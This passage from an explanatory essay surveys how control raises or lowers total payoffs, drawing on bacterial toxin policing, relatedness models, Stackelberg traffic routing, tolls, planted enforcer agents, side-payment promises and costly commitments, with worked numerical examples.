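As with human punishment, an individual can benefit from leaving enforcement to others. A cell that contributes and is immune to the toxin but doesn't make it saves energy and is still protected. In simulations from *Understanding policing as a mechanism of cheater control in cooperating bacteria* (Wechsler, Kümmerli and Dobay, 2019), policing broke down for this reason when mutations could separate contribution, toxin production and immunity. Policing did best when the toxin was potent, lasted a long time and took little energy to make.

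Some bacteria have traits that are hard to separate. In *B. velezensis*, toxin inside the cell switches on the immunity, so a mutant that stopped making toxin would probably become vulnerable to its neighbours. *Trojan horselike T6SS effector TepC mediates both interference competition and exploitative competition* (2024) describes an even tighter link. A single protein both collects iron for the group and destroys the DNA of cells without immunity, so no mutant can save the energy of making the toxin and still supply the iron.

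### How related do the cells have to be?

Relatedness affects both how much policing a group needs and how easily policing can evolve. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, start from a model by Steven Frank in which each individual has a level of competitiveness, z, and a level of policing, a. With Z and A as the group's averages, an individual's reproductive success is

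[A − ca + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − Z(1 − A)].

The first bracket is the individual's share of the group's output, and the second is the output itself, which competition lowers and policing protects. Policing ensures that part of the output is divided equally, while more competitive individuals get more of the rest. The term ca is what an individual loses by policing. An individual that doesn't police avoids this loss and still benefits from everyone else's policing, so selection within the group always works against policing and only selection between groups can favour it.

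Close relatives compete less in this model because a gene that makes its carrier harm relatives also harms copies of itself. Without policing, competitiveness evolves to 1 − r, where r is the relatedness within groups. The table gives the average reproductive success, calculated from the formula with c at 0.1 and competitiveness at its evolved level.

| Relatedness | No policing | Everyone polices at a level of 0.5 |
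|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Policing helps groups of moderately related individuals but slightly harms groups of very close relatives, which have little competition to suppress. Brandvain and Wade found that higher relatedness strengthens the selection between groups that favours policing. But less related groups can end up with more policing, because they have more competition, which makes policing more valuable. In wasps, as predicted, policing is most common in colonies with the lowest relatedness.

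*B. velezensis* cells police one another even though they are clones. The model doesn't cover this case, because the nonproducers carry the same genes as the producers and so aren't competing with them. Killing some nonproducers changes the mix of cell types in the group.

### Toxins that lower the total

Toxins can do great damage when they aren't tied to contributions and the cells have no shared interest in the group. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) collected nine strains of *M. xanthus* from places far apart and starved them together in all 36 possible pairs. All nine strains made spores well on their own.

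In most pairs, at least one strain strongly suppressed the other. In a majority of pairs, the strains harmed each other and made fewer spores in total, and some populations died out. Unlike the cheats in Manhes and Velicer's experiment, the victims here were capable contributors, so suppressing them removed spores without protecting any cooperation.

A strain can still gain from this if its rival loses more, because it then makes up a larger share of the survivors. The plasmids in Kentzoglanakis and colleagues' model can't gain this way for long, because a plasmid that takes over its cell by ruining it can't move to another cell.

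## What makes control raise the total payoff?

Control can raise the total payoff if the controller wants the total to rise or can profit only by making others better off. Game theorists have proposed arrangements of both kinds, and each requires the controller to know, own or enforce something specific.

### Routing part of the traffic

Suppose many drivers travel between two towns. A long road always takes 60 minutes. A short road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 minutes if half do, and so on in proportion. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half the drivers took the long road instead, the average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

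According to *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010), Tim Roughgarden studied a leader who routes a fixed share of the traffic to minimise everyone's travel time. The leader moves first, and the other drivers then pick the fastest route. In this example, the leader sends its drivers down the long road.

| Share of drivers the leader controls | Their travel time (minutes) | Other drivers' travel time | Average |
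|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.75 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |

No driver is worse off than without the leader, but the leader's own drivers gain nothing, and each of them would arrive sooner on the short road. The leader therefore needs authority over their routes, because they would leave the scheme if they could. Even a selfish leader helps a little here. A delivery company that had half the traffic and cared only about its own vans would send half of them down the long road, which would cut its own average time to 52.5 minutes and the average for all drivers to 48.75 minutes.

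In Roughgarden's general method, the leader works out the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time and sends its own traffic along that pattern's slowest routes first, since other drivers avoid them. On parallel roads between two points, a leader with a share α of the traffic can keep total travel time within 1/α times the minimum, however sharply the roads slow down as they fill. Without a leader, total travel time can exceed the minimum by any factor.

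Bonifaci and colleagues proved that this guarantee doesn't extend to all networks. On some networks, even a leader that controls 99% of the traffic can't keep total travel time within a thousand times the minimum, and the same is true for any other multiple. Their construction starts from a network with many separate origins and destinations. The leader can't control all the traffic on every journey, and the drivers it doesn't control choose routes that delay others. The damage grows with the size of the network.

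That result compares traffic under the leader with perfectly routed traffic, so it doesn't mean that the leader makes matters worse. Bonifaci and colleagues also found a strategy that keeps total travel time no higher than it would be if 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic were routed perfectly. If the leader controls 75% of the traffic (α = 0.75), that factor is 1.5. The leader must know the demand and how each road's travel time depends on its traffic. Even then, finding the leader's best strategy is computationally very hard, including on parallel roads.

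### Who sets the toll?

An operator who can't choose drivers' routes can charge tolls instead. If drivers all value time equally, charging them for the delay they cause others leads them to the best traffic pattern. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) describes a general version, in which an operator sets tolls, prices or capacities to pursue its own objective.

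Whether control raises the total payoff depends heavily on the controller's objective. Suppose the long road also gets congested, and takes 12 minutes longer for every 10% of drivers who use it. The table shows tolls on the short road, measured in minutes of drivers' time.

| Toll | Drivers on the short road | Average travel time | Travel time plus toll, for each driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 | 60 |
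| 30 (minimises travel time) | 83% | 55 | 80 |
| 90 (maximises revenue) | 50% | 75 | 120 |

The operator who wants revenue makes the average journey 15 minutes longer than it would be with no toll. Even the best toll leaves drivers worse off unless they get the money back. If the operator shared the revenue equally, each driver would receive money worth 25 minutes and end up better off by the equivalent of 5 minutes.

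The revenue-seeking operator charges too much because drivers who avoid its toll crowd and slow the long road, which makes the remaining drivers willing to pay more to stay off it. If the long road always took 60 minutes, the toll that raised the most revenue would be 30, and it would also minimise travel time. The operator's best toll also maximises the total payoff when the operator can't make the drivers' alternative worse.

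### Planting enforcers in a population

A controller can also place its own agents among players it doesn't control. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a warehouse where robots from different designers work and every robot must return its tools. A newcomer builds a robot that saves time by ignoring this rule. The warehouse's designer can't reprogram that robot, but can program some of its own robots to punish offenders.

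In the model, agents meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, and mutual defection gives each −5. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets −10. The rule is to cooperate, and punishers start defecting once they detect a violation. An offender gains 8 when it meets an ordinary cooperator (10 instead of 2) and loses 7 when it meets a punisher (−5 instead of 2). Breaking the rule therefore raises an agent's expected payoff unless there are at least 8 punishers for every 7 ordinary cooperators.

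The designer would have to own more than half of the rule-abiding population. The same is true with the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the gain and the loss are both 2. A few punishers are enough only if the punishment is much larger than the temptation. If meeting a punisher lowered an offender's payoff by 72 instead of 7, just over 10% would be enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that a punisher in a two-player encounter can do no more than hold the offender to its minmax payoff, so the game's payoffs limit how severe the punishment can be.

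A rule can need fewer punishers if agents have less to gain by breaking it. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0 instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Two cooperators then get the same total payoff as a defector and a cooperator. If the rule requires both players to cooperate, two-thirds of the rule-abiding agents must be punishers. One-third is enough if the rule requires one player in each pair to defect and the other to cooperate, and agents take each role equally often. Fewer punishers are needed because the defector already gets the highest possible payoff and the cooperator could gain only 5 by breaking the rule.

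The designer's agents must see or hear about what happens in each encounter. Other designers must know about the punishment and that nobody can switch it off. If those designers respond rationally, nobody breaks the rule and the punishers never have to act, whereas bacteria that police one another with toxins do.

Some agents learn by trial and error instead of reasoning about threats. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the controlled agent as a teacher of such a learner, whose moves affect the payoff of each of the learner's actions. Teaching cannot work if the wrong action's lowest payoff is higher than the right action's highest. For example, if the right action gives the learner 3 or −2 and the wrong one gives it 5 or 6, the learner will settle on the wrong one whatever the teacher does. Some teaching is possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation gives the learner more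 than mutual defection, but the teacher has to vary its moves.

### Paying others to cooperate

Players can also change each other's incentives with money. Suppose each player in the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma makes a binding promise to pay the other 2 if the other cooperates. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

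If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but has to pay 2, so defecting brings no gain. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and with slightly larger payments, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, warn that self-interested players have a reason to make different promises. If Column promises to pay 2, Row can promise to return that 2 and to pay Column 1.1 for cooperating. Row then has no reason to cooperate, so it defects. Column still cooperates, because it gets 1.1 instead of 1. Row gets 3.9 instead of 3, and the total falls from 6 to 5.

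Their test for two-player games starts with what each player could get if it alone could make promises. In this game that is almost 4, which is the 5 from exploiting a cooperator minus a payment of just over 1. Promises can't sustain an outcome that gives either player less than this, because that player could cancel the other's promises and add its own. Mutual cooperation fails the test because the highest total is 6, too little for both players to get almost 4. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, each player could get only 3 by making promises alone, and mutual cooperation would pass.

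Promises can even destroy a good outcome that the players would have reached without them. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with an unequal version of Chicken:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when Row swerves and Column goes straight, and this outcome is an equilibrium. But Row can commit to going straight by promising to pay Column 20 if that outcome occurs. The promise makes going straight Row's better move whatever Column does, so Column swerves. Row then gets 2 instead of 1, Column gets 0 instead of 2, and Row never has to pay the 20.

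Outsiders may benefit when promises fail to raise the players' total payoff. In the duopoly where firms choose quantities, each firm could earn at least 0.2 if it alone could make promises. These amounts add up to at least 0.4, but a monopoly would earn only 0.25, so the firms can't use such promises to sustain the monopoly output, and buyers keep the lower price. Firms that compete on price can sustain the monopoly price if each promises to compensate the other for undercutting.

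Jackson and Wilkie found that promises of payment lead to the highest total payoff when only one player's action affects the other. In Ronald Coase's example, a steel mill's output harms a laundry, and the laundry can pay the mill to produce less. The laundry can't change what the mill would earn by refusing, so it does best by making the combined payoff as large as possible and paying the mill just enough to accept.

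With three or more players, promises can sustain any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some existing equilibrium. Each player can promise to pay every other player a ruinous sum if it deviates from the agreed outcome. A recipient could cancel this deterrent only by promising to refund all the sums, although it would receive just one. Two players can get the same benefit by having a third party hold deposits. But every equilibrium of the original game remains possible, including the bad ones, and Jackson and Wilkie don't consider groups of players who cancel promises together.

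They also argue that the order of the players' offers matters little. But *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a response to their work, found that more efficient equilibria can survive if two players take turns than if they make offers at the same time. In either case, the players need transferable payoffs, actions that a court can verify, and a court that will enforce every promise.

### Promising a little at a time

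Geffner and colleagues let players add to their promises only in small, capped amounts that everyone sees. Another round follows only if all players agree to continue. Players can also promise to destroy part of their own payoff instead of giving it to someone else.

In the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could promise in each round to destroy a further 0.1 of their payoff if they defect against a cooperator. After 20 rounds, exploiting a cooperator gives 3 instead of 5, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Row can't make the selfish offer described above, because that requires a promise of more than 1. If Row makes any unexpected promise, Column ends the promising and both defect. Changes of 0.1 are too small to undermine this threat, since cooperating against a defector gives 0 instead of 1.

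Small steps can also protect a player from a bad deal. In another of their games, each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If both choose B, Row gets 10 and Column gets −3. If their choices differ, each gets −2. With a single unlimited promise, Row needs to offer only 1 to make B a best reply for Column, which leaves Column with −2. With a cap of 1 per round, Row can add 1 in each of six rounds, after which both choosing B gives Row 4 and Column 3. If Row stops early, both play A and get 0, so Row keeps going.

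Geffner and colleagues prove that, with a small enough cap, players can reach any division of the highest total that gives each of them more than some existing equilibrium does. This equilibrium must be "non-degenerate", as most are, which ensures that small changes to the payoffs don't eliminate it.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong otherwise. Two players have an equilibrium that gives each 5, but Row would also get 5 from another move. A tiny promise by Row breaks the tie and eliminates this equilibrium. The players end up in a different one, where Row gets 9 and Column gets 2. The total rises from 10 to 11, but Column loses 3, and the players can no longer reach the best outcome, which would give each 6.

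The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible but doesn't guarantee that players will reach them. They may disagree about how to divide the gains, although Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default such as an equal split. Someone also has to enforce the cap, or a player could return to the large promises that caused the trouble.

### A leader who can both act and pay

A company commits to its own policies and also to its employees' bonuses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders with both powers. Being able to pay doesn't make such a leader benevolent, as one of their examples shows:

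| | Left | Right | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Top** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |

Without commitment, Row plays Bottom and Column plays Middle, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 2. Row would prefer Column to play Left, but if Row always played Bottom, it would have to pay 2 to Column for the switch, which is all Row would gain. Row does better by committing to play Top a third of the time and to pay 1 to Column whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of Column's moves then gives Column 2/3 on average, and Column breaks the tie in Row's favour by playing Left. Row averages 1/3, so the total payoff falls from 2 to 1.

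Row's payoff is the total minus Column's fallback, which is what Column could get by refusing the payment. Playing Top a third of the time lowers the total by 1 but lowers Column's fallback by 4/3, from 2 to 2/3, so Row gains 1/3. If Row couldn't affect Column's fallback, it would choose whatever made the total largest. Letting the leader make payments wouldn't prevent the loss in the earlier K game when K is 4, because there too the leader gains by lowering the follower's fallback.

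The leader also needs to know what its followers want. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can quickly find the best commitment against one follower whose payoffs the leader knows. The problem becomes very hard with two followers who respond simultaneously, or with one follower whose preferences are uncertain. Letting the leader send private recommendations makes the two-follower problem easy, but doesn't help when preferences are uncertain.

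### When the agreement itself uses up resources

Payments and promises may require lawyers, monitoring or time. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) examines when agreements are worth making despite these requirements, in a population where firms tend to copy more successful ones.

Two firms each choose between a high-value and a low-value technology. In the main example, the technologies bring in 6 and 2, and each requires an investment of 1. If the firms choose different technologies, they earn 5 and 1. If they choose the same one, each firm brings in only a fraction α of its value, where a smaller α means fiercer competition. Two firms with the high-value technology therefore each earn 6α − 1.

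Before choosing a technology, a firm can pay to arrange an agreement that the two firms will choose different ones. The firm with the better technology then compensates the other so that both get the same payoff. A firm that breaks the agreement must pay a penalty. The arrangement works only if someone can enforce both payments.

| α | Total if both choose high value | Total with an agreement that takes 0.1 to arrange | Total with an agreement that takes 2 to arrange |
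|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.9 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 4 |

Ogbo and colleagues calculated that firms that propose agreements have the evolutionary advantage when α is below 0.658 if arranging an agreement costs 0.1, and below 0.5 if it costs 2. With a large enough penalty for breaking agreements, these are also the values of α in the table at which an agreement stops raising the total payoff.

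Above these values, allowing agreements can lower the population's average payoff. When α is 0.7, two firms earn more together if both choose the high-value technology than if they choose different ones, so a firm that proposes an agreement pays for a worse outcome. In the simulations, the loss was larger when firms had only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies, because unsuccessful ones can then remain common.

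In larger groups, firms may also fail to arrange agreements that would help everyone. Suppose there are five firms, only two can use the high-value technology without competing, and α is 0.5. The firms earn a total of 1 if all five choose that technology, but 13 if two choose it and three choose the other. In this version of the model, however, only proposers pay to arrange an agreement, so firms that accept agreements but never propose them benefit without paying. By the paper's formula, proposers lose their advantage over these firms once an agreement costs more than about 1.05 to arrange. An agreement that cost 5 would still raise the group's total by 7, but firms willing to propose it would tend to die out. The two-firm version avoids this problem because the compensation makes both firms share the cost of arranging the agreement.
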